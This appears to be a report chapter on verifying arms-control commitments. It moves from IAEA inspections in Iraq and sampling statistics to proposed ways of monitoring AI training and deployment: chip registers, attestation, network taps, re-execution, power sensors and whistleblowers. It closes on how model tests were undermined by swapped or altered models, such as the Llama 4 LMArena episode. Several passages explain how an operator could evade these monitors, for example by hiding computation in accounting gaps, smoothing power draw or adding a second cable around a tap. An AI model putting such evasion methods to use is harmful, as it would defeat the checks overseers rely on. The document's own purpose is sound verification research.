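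After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it had that could be used for nuclear weapons, and told the IAEA to inspect. On 18 April 1991 Iraq denied having any such material. Nine days later it submitted a longer list. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the new list named 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim but left out the uranium enrichment sites at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat and the weapons facilities at Al Atheer.

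The first inspectors arrived in May. They soon located most of the nuclear material that had been under safeguards, including used reactor fuel that Iraqi staff had buried in farmland during the bombing. The old declaration had been fairly accurate about that material, but not about the rest of Iraq's nuclear work. At Tuwaitha, somebody had done further damage to buildings after the air raids and scattered debris over the traces of earlier work. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, inspectors noticed a far larger electricity supply than such a factory would need.

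Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha just after the inspectors had left. The discs were magnets for separating uranium isotopes, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and abandoned. When the second team asked to enter a military camp where the magnets were, Iraqi officials kept the team out for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The team then went to another camp without warning. While officials argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment.

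On 7 July Iraq admitted in a new declaration that it had worked on three methods of enriching uranium and had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. In September inspectors seized documents on nuclear weapon design, and Iraqi authorities held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for days to try to get the papers back. The Iraq Inquiry, an official British investigation, quotes an assessment that Iraq could have made its first nuclear weapon by 1993 if the war had not interrupted the work.

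The inspectors found all this with powers that few states would grant voluntarily. Iraq had just lost a war, the Security Council had ordered it to open its sites, and foreign intelligence services were supplying leads. Even so, Iraq withheld many of its documents on enrichment and weapon design until 1995, when the man who had run its weapons programmes defected. The case is good evidence that inspections can uncover a hidden programme, but weaker evidence that they would under an ordinary treaty.

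### What the Additional Protocol added

Iraq's original safeguards agreement covered all its nuclear material, declared or not. The IAEA could request a special inspection if it thought a state's information was inadequate. In practice, inspectors on routine inspections could enter only agreed points within declared facilities. They could go elsewhere only if they had some reason to ask and the state consented.

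In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that gives inspectors more information and access. A state that accepts it describes every building on its nuclear sites and reports its nuclear research, its uranium mines, and its manufacture and export of certain equipment. Inspectors can check these reports against each other. For example, they would ask why a country with no declared enrichment plant has a factory that makes parts for enrichment machines.

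Inspectors can then visit any place on a nuclear site to make sure it holds no undeclared material. They can also ask to visit other locations to resolve doubts about whether the declaration is correct and complete. They usually give at least 24 hours' notice, but they can give two hours or less if they are already inspecting the site. They may take environmental samples, often by wiping surfaces, because tiny particles can reveal what people handled in a room that now looks empty.

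The state can ask for managed access, which protects commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons. For example, the state might cover a control panel or choose the inspectors' route through a building. Managed access must still let the IAEA give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there.

Baute argued that with this authority the IAEA would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, since inspectors could have entered neighboring buildings at two hours' notice. They might not have found Tarmiya, which was not on any declared nuclear site, without a tip about where to look. The Protocol also binds only the states that accept it. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* reports that 148 countries had signed an Additional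 Protocol by October 2017 and that 129 protocols were in force. A government planning to cheat has an obvious reason to reject it, although refusing may arouse suspicion.

### How many sites to visit

Inspectors can rarely check everything, so they take a random sample. Suppose a state has declared *N* sites and is misusing *d* of them. If inspectors visit *n* sites, each misused site has a chance of about 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping a visit, and the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Let *b* be the chance of missing the breach that the inspectors are willing to accept. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the IAEA's basic formula:

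*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*)), rounded up to a whole number.

Take a hypothetical AI treaty under which a state has declared 200 data halls, the rooms in data centres where the chips run. It is secretly using 10 of them for forbidden training. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing this, then *b* is 0.05 and

*n* = 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) = 200 × (1 − 0.741) ≈ 51.8,

so they must visit 52 halls. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives 51. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* shows that the exact answer is never more than three below the IAEA's figure in cases relevant to safeguards.

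The number of visits depends heavily on how many halls the cheating takes up:

| Misused halls out of 200 | Visits for a 50% chance of detection | Visits for 90% | Visits for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 180 | 190 |
| 2 | 59 | 137 | 156 |
| 5 | 26 | 74 | 91 |
| 10 | 14 | 42 | 52 |
| 20 | 7 | 22 | 28 |

A state that can fit its forbidden work into one hall is very hard to catch by sampling. Negotiators would need to decide how much computing amounts to a serious breach, much as the IAEA did when it set a threshold of 8 kg for plutonium, and work out the smallest number of halls that could supply it. The state could also use fewer halls for longer. The IAEA has the same problem with "protracted diversion", in which a state removes a little material at a time until it has enough.

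These figures assume that an inspector who enters a misused hall always recognises the misuse. If inspectors recognise it only half the time, 52 visits give about a 76% chance of detection instead of 95%. Telling one computation from another is a separate technical problem.

A bigger gap is that inspectors sample only from the declared list. If the state does its forbidden training in an undeclared 201st hall, inspectors won't find it even if they visit all 200 declared halls. More visits would not have helped in Iraq either, as long as inspectors kept returning to the same quarter of Tuwaitha. To find an undeclared site, a verifier needs evidence from outside the list, such as electricity use, equipment purchases, satellite images or reports from informants.

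### The price of a false alarm

Each visit can also produce a false alarm, a finding of a possible breach when there was none. Suppose each visit has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the visits are independent, and the state is keeping its promise everywhere. The chance that all 52 visits pass without a false alarm is 0.99^52, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one is about 41%. To reduce that chance to 5%, inspectors would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per visit.

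An alarm is therefore weak evidence on its own. Suppose a government initially saw a 10% chance that its rival was misusing ten declared halls. After 52 visits, it should lower that estimate to about 0.5% if there were no alarms, and raise it to only about 21% if there was at least one. If it denounced the treaty because of an alarm, it would probably be accusing an innocent party.

Inspectors could raise fewer alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but they would then miss more real breaches. Nuclear inspectors face this trade-off in plants that handle plutonium as powder or liquid, because the measured stock never quite matches the records. Suppose that in one such plant, measurement errors alone cause a mismatch with a standard deviation of 4 kg. If the IAEA accepts a 1% false-alarm probability, a common choice, it investigates when more than about 9.3 kg appears to be missing. A thief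 who takes 8 kg then has a 37% chance of setting off the alarm. With a 5% false-alarm probability, the threshold falls to about 6.6 kg and the chance of detection rises to 64%.

A better remedy is usually to check again before accusing anyone. If a second examination of the same hall also has a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first's, a compliant hall will fail both once in 10,000 times. The second examination has to use a different instrument or method, because a badly calibrated meter will produce the same error twice. The state also needs a chance to explain the result, and inspectors need to preserve the evidence while it does so.

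### When a state decides not to cheat

Verification can succeed without ever catching anyone. A state that weighs up the costs and benefits has reason to comply if

*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* is the cost of being caught and *G* is the gain from cheating. With a 95% chance of detection, the cost has to be only slightly larger than the gain. With a 50% chance it has to be more than twice as large, and with a 20% chance more than five times.

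This version assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even if caught. If other states can act early enough to take the gain away, the cheater benefits only when it is not caught, and the condition becomes *p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *G*. At a 50% chance of detection, *C* then has to exceed *G* but need not be twice as large, so early detection can make up for a milder punishment.

A state that cheats will choose the method it thinks is least likely to be detected, so *p* should be the chance of detecting that method. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching misuse in declared halls but outsiders have a 10% chance of noticing a secret one, a cheating state will build the secret one, and its loss from getting caught, *C*, must be more than ten times the gain to deter it. The state also acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. *C* depends on other governments. If a leader expects them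 to do nothing because they need his country's oil or fear its army, even certain detection will not deter him.

Nobody can measure these quantities well. The IAEA describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", but expects it to grow with the agency's ability to detect. Baute thought the inspections in Iraq after 1991 had deterred any forbidden activity of significant scale. That fits what inspectors later found, but Iraq was also under sanctions, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the inspections.

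### How much verification is enough?

Some governments and critics of arms control have wanted near certainty that the other side is complying. Others have settled for confidence that they would discover a serious breach in time to respond. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, defended the second standard in 1979, when the Senate was considering the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. He thought the United States had to be able to detect, in time to respond, any cheating large enough to threaten it.

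The IAEA similarly says that absolute assurance is impossible and that it aims for "credible" assurance. Sampling can show that a large breach among declared sites is unlikely, but no finite search can show that a country has no hidden sites. If negotiators insist on certainty, they will get no agreement, and the other side may openly do what they feared it would do in secret.

The weeks before the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how verification can go wrong. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that after 247 inspections at 147 sites, his teams had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but needed more time to finish. Governments that already believed in a hidden programme saw little proof in the failure to find one, and the United States and its allies invaded later that month. The American-led search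 that followed found nothing to contradict the IAEA.

Those who want more certainty still have a point. Iraq deceived inspectors for a decade, and if verification is designed to catch only big breaches, a patient cheat can commit many small ones. Early warning is also worthless if governments spend a year arguing about what it means. Even a small breach could sometimes be decisive. One hidden nuclear weapon would matter little if both countries had thousands, but a great deal if both had given theirs up.

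So the standard should depend on how large a breach would have to be to cause real harm, and whether the other parties could respond before the harm became irreversible. The timing of inspections can matter more than their thoroughness. Suppose the forbidden training in ten declared halls takes three months, after which the state has its model and can copy it anywhere. One round of 52 visits a year, on an unpredictable date, has a 95% chance of detecting the misuse if it is going on at the time. But the round has only a one in four chance of falling within those three months, so the overall chance of detection is about 24%. Inspecting five randomly chosen halls every month would take 60 visits a year, only slightly more work. Each round would have only a 23% chance of detecting the misuse, but three rounds would fall within the three months, for a combined chance of about 54%.

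If the state knows the date of the annual round, it can start the day after, and the 24% falls to zero. Iraq had a similar plan for its declared uranium. According to *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraqi officials later admitted they had intended to divert all their highly enriched uranium after the routine inspection of November 1990 and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991. On a six-monthly schedule, the inspectors would have returned in about May.

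## How commitments on AI training and deployment could be verified

A ban on possessing certain AI models would be almost impossible to verify. Unlike plutonium, which nuclear inspectors can weigh, a model is a file, and a copy works as well as the original. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Most proposals instead limit the computation used to train or run models, and verify the limit by monitoring the chips that perform it.

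### Why most proposals start from chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, gives five technical reasons for focusing verification on compute. Frontier AI needs a huge amount of it. The compute sits in large buildings that outsiders can notice. Governments can withhold chips, but anyone can copy data and algorithms. Engineers can measure what chips do. Finally, few companies make or own the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the rest of the supply chain is just as concentrated. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

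These reasons may weaken with time. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed limit gradually allows more dangerous models. Harack and colleagues assume that this progress may be rapid, and that developers will learn to spread a training run over many distant sites at little cost. Compute is also politically sensitive. Some countries already restrict chip exports, and a government subject to these restrictions may see a chip register as a better way to enforce them.

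According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to confirm that an operator's chips did the work it declared, that known data centres did nothing else, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. The verifier may also have to test the declared models, which is an evaluation problem.

### What a 5% gap could hide

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 100,000 chips. Each can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. In 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, the site does

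100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The operator's records account for 95% of this computation. The other 5% is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens two and a half times.

Whether the gap matters depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements that would ban training above a set total of compute. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is for a coalition led by the United States and China and sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. Of the other three, one sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP and two at 10²⁷.

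| Training limit (FLOP) | Size of the 5% gap | Unexplained share of the site's work that would reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 16 times the limit | 0.3% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.6 times the limit | 3.2% |
| 10²⁶ (not in the drafts) | 16% of the limit | 32% |
| 10²⁷ | 1.6% of the limit | More than the whole site can do in 90 days |

Under the strictest limit, the operator could hide 15 forbidden runs in the gap. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, it would need the combined gaps of about 64 such sites to complete one. The strictest draft also limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP, and the gap is over 150 times that.

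Gaps can also add up. If the limit is 10²⁵, a verifier might accept a 3% gap each quarter because it is slightly too small for a forbidden run. But an operator that saved its progress and continued the same run each quarter could use more than three and a half times the limit in a year.

The 40% utilisation figure is another source of error. If the chips really achieve 45% and the operator reports 40%, the site does 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP more than it records. That is more than twice the 5% gap, even though the verifier has counted every chip correctly. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation among the unsolved research problems.

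### Chip registers and location

A register would record each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. It would show where computation could happen but not what the chips compute. Its users would have to trust the factory's records and be sure that nobody moves or swaps chips afterwards.

Inspectors and cameras can check that the chips stay in place. Alternatively, a chip could prove its rough location by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if an answer comes back within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 km from the server. An operator can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, because anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements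 About AI Development*, think chips need better protection against tampering before rival states could rely on this method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness, places registers and software-based location tracking in the near term.

Registering new chips would be much easier than finding the existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as in the example. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house the chips in only 15% of cases, although it looked only for large buildings.

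### Certificates from the chips

Chips could also provide evidence of what they ran. With secure boot, a chip starts only software that carries an approved signature. With confidential computing, it runs a program in an environment that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip could then issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program and model it ran.

On-chip verification would give a verifier the most detailed view of any method, but it also requires the most trust. The verifier relies on the chip's designer, its factory, its built-in software and the secrecy of its key. Chinese officials would have to believe that an American designer had not left a back door for its own government, and American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that some recent chips already offer confidential computing, but that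 it probably won't withstand attacks by every state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes commercial attestation as near-term, and on-chip FLOP counters and attestation strong enough for governance as still needing research. States might also have to replace older chips that lack the security features.

Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. In theory, a zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove a statement about a computation without revealing the model or the data. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already give outsiders this kind of proof. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* treats such proofs as a replacement for other checks if they mature. Cankaya's view is safer for planning, since a treaty would need proofs about enormous computations.

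### Network taps

A network tap copies or intercepts the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for one that would work in data centres with 100,000 chips or more. It sits on every connection between the data centre and the outside world. For each piece of data, it calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal its contents. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

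Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility that checks it. If the operator misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of including at least one misreported record, because 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96. The number of challenges needed doesn't grow with the traffic. If every record represented the same amount of work, 0.1% of the example site's computation for the quarter would be about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the strictest limit on full training runs.

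The operator fears that the device will leak its secrets, so a passive glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier. Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other, though both still rely on guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that no data leaves by another route. Nobody has built the device yet, but its designers expect a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months.

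The design makes it hard to take the results of secret work out of a data centre, but it doesn't directly reveal the work. To observe the work directly, a verifier would need taps on the cables between the machines inside. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap between racks of chips misses data sent between chips in the same rack.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting network traffic instead of recording it. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to the weights, while chips that answer users' questions send out only text. A group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow link to everything else could serve users but could not efficiently join a large run. This setup requires only small changes to existing equipment. The verifier needs physical access to check those changes but never sees any code. The method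 becomes less effective as developers learn to train over slow links.

### Partial re-execution

To check that declared work is genuine, a verifier can rerun some of it. The operator provides the code, data and saved states of the model for a few randomly chosen stretches of work. The verifier repeats those stretches on trusted machines and compares the results with the record. Once satisfied with the records, the verifier subtracts the declared work from the most the chips could have done. The difference is the gap in the example.

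Both sides have to trust the machines that rerun the computations, because these would handle one side's most valuable secrets and produce the evidence the other relies on. Scher and Thiergart consider this very difficult. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides inspect and that can run computations without revealing private data. Comparing the results is also hard, because the same AI computation can give slightly different results each time. The verifier has to allow for small differences without being so lenient that false records pass.

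Re-execution shows that the declared work could have produced the declared results, but not that the chips did nothing else. A memory wipe could supplement it. The verifier has the operator fill the machine's memory with specified numbers, then asks for a random selection of them, too quickly for the operator to recalculate them. If the answers are right, the memory has little room for anything hidden. *Memory Wipes* (samdorey) reports tests of parts of this method on real hardware and estimates that wiping one of NVIDIA's GB200 systems would take about 43 minutes without its disks and perhaps 24 hours with them. If a full wipe took 24 hours, doing one every week would use a seventh of an operator's computing time, which operators would be hard to persuade to accept.

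In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes a pilot it is building that combines network taps with re-execution on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The algorithms are well ahead of the rest of the system. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the startup Lucid Computing, cites an Amodo progress review that rates the security of the re-execution servers and the checking of installed taps as behind schedule. At the time of that review, nobody had begun paying experts to attack a re-execution system.

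### Power and other analogue sensors

An analogue sensor measures a physical quantity such as electric current. It can show what kind of work a chip is doing, because training a model and answering questions draw power in different patterns. The operator can use software to falsify the chip's own readings, but not those of a meter that the verifier owns and guards.

Results on single chips improved quickly in 2026. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), a program distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of an H200's power draw. The researchers also disguised training in four ways. For three of them, a detector built without examples of that disguise still identified the training at least 99% of the time.

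*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a way to detect hidden training without any examples of forbidden work. Kimpson recorded the supply current of an H200 doing only permitted work and had a program flag anything that looked different. On the test day, the program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method depends on a good recording. If the recording leaves out a type of permitted work, the alarm usually goes off constantly, so the mistake is obvious. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble.

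At one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. A single alarm is too little data to estimate the rate well, but even a rate a thousand times lower would produce 11 an hour. A verifier would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips showing the same pattern at once, as they would in a large run. Kimpson also used a tiny model, with 168 million weights, and didn't test the detector against an operator who studies it and adjusts the disguise.

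Measuring a whole site would need far fewer sensors. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, power use across the data centre jumped by tens of megawatts at once. Scher and Thiergart think an operator could probably smooth out such jumps with a small loss of speed. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a detector for training based on a site's total power use, but the evidence comes from simulated data centres.

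### Inspectors

Inspectors can count chips, follow cables, install cameras and check that nobody has tampered with the sensors, but they can't see what the chips are computing. The inspected state has to trust them not to spy or plant devices, and the other side has to trust that they saw everything they needed to. Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could begin immediately, given access, and could often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet.

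Better technology would still need inspectors, because an operator could bypass a tap by laying a second cable, or a current sensor by giving the chip another power supply. Cankaya's design uses few trusted chips but requires continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre and what they touch. It reduces what inspectors need to know about the computation, which may make inspections easier to accept.

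### Whistleblowers

An employee may know what a hidden project is for, which no sensor can measure. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to set up, because other fields already use them. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a breach has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 87% if 200 people know and about 18% if 20 do. The real chance may be lower, since a government would pick people it trusts and could threaten their families. The verifier also has to judge whether an informant is honest, mistaken or sent to mislead it.

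The governments that signed the Paris Declaration promised confidential channels for reporting systemic risks. If each government runs its own channel, an employee who knows that their government is violating a treaty would have to report it to that same government. A treaty would need an international channel, and probably a safe place for the informant to live.

### National technical means

States can use satellites and intelligence, together known as national technical means, to look for sites missing from a declaration. A state that does this relies on its own analysts, but it may have trouble persuading others of what it finds without revealing its sources. The United States and China already have these tools.

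Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody tries to hide them. At that size, the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10,000-chip figure comes from one open study, so intelligence agencies may do better. If a state hides its work, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice.

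How much this matters again depends on the training limit. At the speed and utilisation in the example, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but would need eight years to reach 10²⁷. With 1,000 chips, it would reach 10²⁴ in a month and 10²⁷ in 79 years. A verifier can therefore largely concentrate on sites that satellites have a fair chance of finding if the limit is among the loosest, but under the strictest limits it would have to find buildings that look like supermarkets or track nearly every chip from the factory.

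### How soon could this work?

The main overviews are the UN brief, the US-China paper that Shih and colleagues published on 24 November 2026, and the reports by Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues. They differ partly because they start from different assumptions.

| Overview | Starting point | Readiness and lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Strong political will, and cheating by well-resourced states | Inspections at once, most other methods after years of research |
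| UN Scientific Advisory Board, June 2025 | A step-by-step approach that begins with reporting | Reporting is feasible now, while estimates for hardware run from two years to never |
| Baker and colleagues, July 2025 | Large-scale use only, meaning thousands of chips for several months | Methods based on people first, with no date for the technical ones |
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Small sites matter, algorithms improve fast, and secret uses need checking too | Rules on data-centre computation not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |
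| Shih and colleagues, November 2026 | US-China cooperation on specific claims that each side can check | Mechanisms of varying maturity that need more research and testing |

Experts disagree most about hardware. The most optimistic experts the UN Board heard from thought states could have verification hardware in large-scale production within two years, for tens of millions of dollars. The most pessimistic thought it impossible. Scher and Thiergart were nearly as optimistic about one design, a secure processor attached to existing chips, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years. Harack and colleagues allow five years, but their estimate also includes the time states need to install the equipment and agree to trust it.

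Researchers also disagree on how small a site a verifier can ignore. Baker and colleagues exempt small-scale computing, which protects privacy and keeps the task manageable. Scher and Thiergart worry that many sites with 5,000 chips each could train one large model together, and Harack and colleagues plan for that possibility. If distributed training becomes cheap, a system that checks only big data centres will miss a major way of training large models.

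Some useful verification is achievable according to all the sources except the UN brief, which gives no single view of the hardware. But the sources are not independent. Scher is a co-author of the report by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage is a co-author of both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. The UN Board thanked Baker, Harack and Scher for joining the expert discussion behind its brief. The sources' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

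The 2026 experiments have strengthened the technical case, especially for power measurement. Scher and Thiergart had thought it would be hard to classify work by power use without temporary access to the operator's code, but this now works well in single-chip tests. Field tests are still tiny, though. Lucid Computing is starting an 18-month trial of its system on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute's experts will attack the system using a plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance, and the partners will publish the results even if the attacks succeed. Lucid says the system is not good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has solved scaling to 100,000 chips.

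Two years from the UN brief would be mid-2027, when Lucid's trial may still be running. Production at scale by then looks very unlikely. Five years seems more plausible, but that assumes serious effort throughout, and it isn't clear that governments have started. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Until the hardware is ready, a treaty could begin with the reporting scheme in the UN brief, in which developers announce large training runs in advance and compute providers check for an announcement before renting out the compute. That would catch an ordinary company that ignored the rules, but not a government with its own chips.

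### Limits on training and limits on deployment

A large training run is a fairly good target for verification because it occupies thousands of connected chips for weeks, and a treaty can define a breach as exceeding a set number of FLOP. Deployment is harder to verify because the finished model can run almost anywhere. A 100-billion-weight model fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100s, and each copy can run without a connection to the others.

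For a rule on deployment, a gap in the accounts that would be trivial under a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP could hide a large number of AI agents. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per weight, so the 5% gap of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would let this model write about 78 trillion tokens. That is as many as 100,000 copies would write in 90 days at 100 tokens a second each. Chips are usually less efficient at writing text than at training, but even a tenth of the efficiency would be enough to run 10,000 copies.

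Some of the methods also work for only one kind of rule. Slow external links hinder large training runs but don't stop a group of chips from running a forbidden model. Chips that can only run models would likewise help enforce a ban on training but not on use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report notes a growing market for chips specialised in running models. It warns that a determined state might still train on them, so a treaty would need chips designed to prevent training.

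Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting deployment by keeping a model's weights inside a few well-guarded data centres and monitoring them closely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes how to build such sites with existing technology. These sites are meant to stop foreign spies from stealing a model, but a treaty would also have to stop the owner from copying the model before moving it there.

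Training and deployment also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Much of the computation goes into writing answers, so this kind of training may look like ordinary use most of the time. If a treaty limited only training or only deployment, developers would have an incentive to label their work as whichever was not limited.

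### Use inside the developer

Verifying internal deployment is harder still. Foreign officials can buy access to a publicly released model, and customers may notice if the company replaces it, but no outsider can send a question to a model that only the developer's own staff use. The developer may run it on declared chips in a declared building, alongside permitted work.

Internal use could still matter a great deal, because a developer can use a strong unreleased model to help build the next one. Amodo gives several examples of claims to verify, including that a developer's internal AI research uses a specific model that has passed certain tests. One of Cankaya's example rules would require approval before any deployment, including internal deployment. Cankaya thinks total FLOP, or the split between training and use, is not enough to check such a rule, and wants evidence identifying every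 run of a model. The operator would keep that evidence, and the verifier would check random samples in a sealed environment. Even so, a developer would have to record everything its researchers asked their models, and a government would have to do the same for its military and spies.

The network tap that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed is less useful here because they planned it around traffic to outside customers, and a model doing research inside the data centre may send out very little. The idea behind a better training method might take up only a page, so it would probably be harder to detect leaving the data centre than stolen weights, which are a large file.

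The parties would also have to agree on what counts as internal deployment. A developer has to run a new model to test it, so a ban on running unapproved models would prevent the tests needed for approval. If an engineer asks the new model to fix a bug in the testing software, it is unclear whether that is testing or use. A treaty could count a model as deployed once it uses more than a certain amount of computation, or once it is allowed to change the company's own code. The first would be easier to measure, but the second may be closer to what worries people about internal use.

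A comment on the online version of Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, suggests verifying the use of models first and relying on later audits of finished models until training can be verified. Most draft agreements instead begin with a limit on training. Verifying use first would cover models that already exist, but it would need a far more intrusive system from the start. In the next few years, an employee is more likely than any instrument to reveal that a developer is using an unapproved model internally.

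## What happens to a test when the tested party wants to deceive

Even a verifier that could account for every chip in a data centre might have to test the models trained there. A treaty could, for example, require a model to pass a safety test before deployment, or forbid models that can carry out certain cyberattacks. Programmes like Singapore's already offer tests, but IMDA designed its tests for owners who want to find faults in their own products.

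An assurance result is informative only if four premises are true: the tester examined the same model that people will use, the owner did not pick the published result from a larger set, the system behaves under test as it does in use, and the test cases resemble real use. The bank with the chatbot has good reason to ensure all four are true, since it will have to handle the complaints if one is false. But each premise has failed in practice, sometimes without anyone lying outright.

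### A different model from the one on sale

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt and picks the better of two answers from unnamed models, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, and announced an LMArena rating of 1417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Willison pointed out in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released.

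LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, which suggests that Meta had tuned it to win votes. LMArena ranked the released version 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

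In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not explicitly ban customised versions and the entry had "Experimental" in its name. LMArena replied that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Still, anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its rank got a different model from the one LMArena had ranked.

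Customers who rent a model through an online service have even less to go on, because they see only its answers. The service can save money by running a smaller model, or a compressed one that stores each weight with fewer digits. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked 31 pairings of company and model, covering nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models. They sent the same prompts to each company's service and to the weights Meta had published, and tested whether the two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain. Eleven of the 31 pairings failed. In some cases the company may have compressed the model or made a programming mistake, and the test cannot distinguish error from fraud. Either way, a safety report on Meta's weights would not quite have described what those customers were using.

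The problem is worse among unofficial resellers, which are popular in places where the developers do not sell directly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such resellers used in 187 academic papers. They checked 24 models from three popular resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers. Some resold models scored nearly twice as high for harmful answers as the official ones, and others scored lower. A researcher who ran safety tests through a reseller could therefore have rated the official model as more or less safe than it is.

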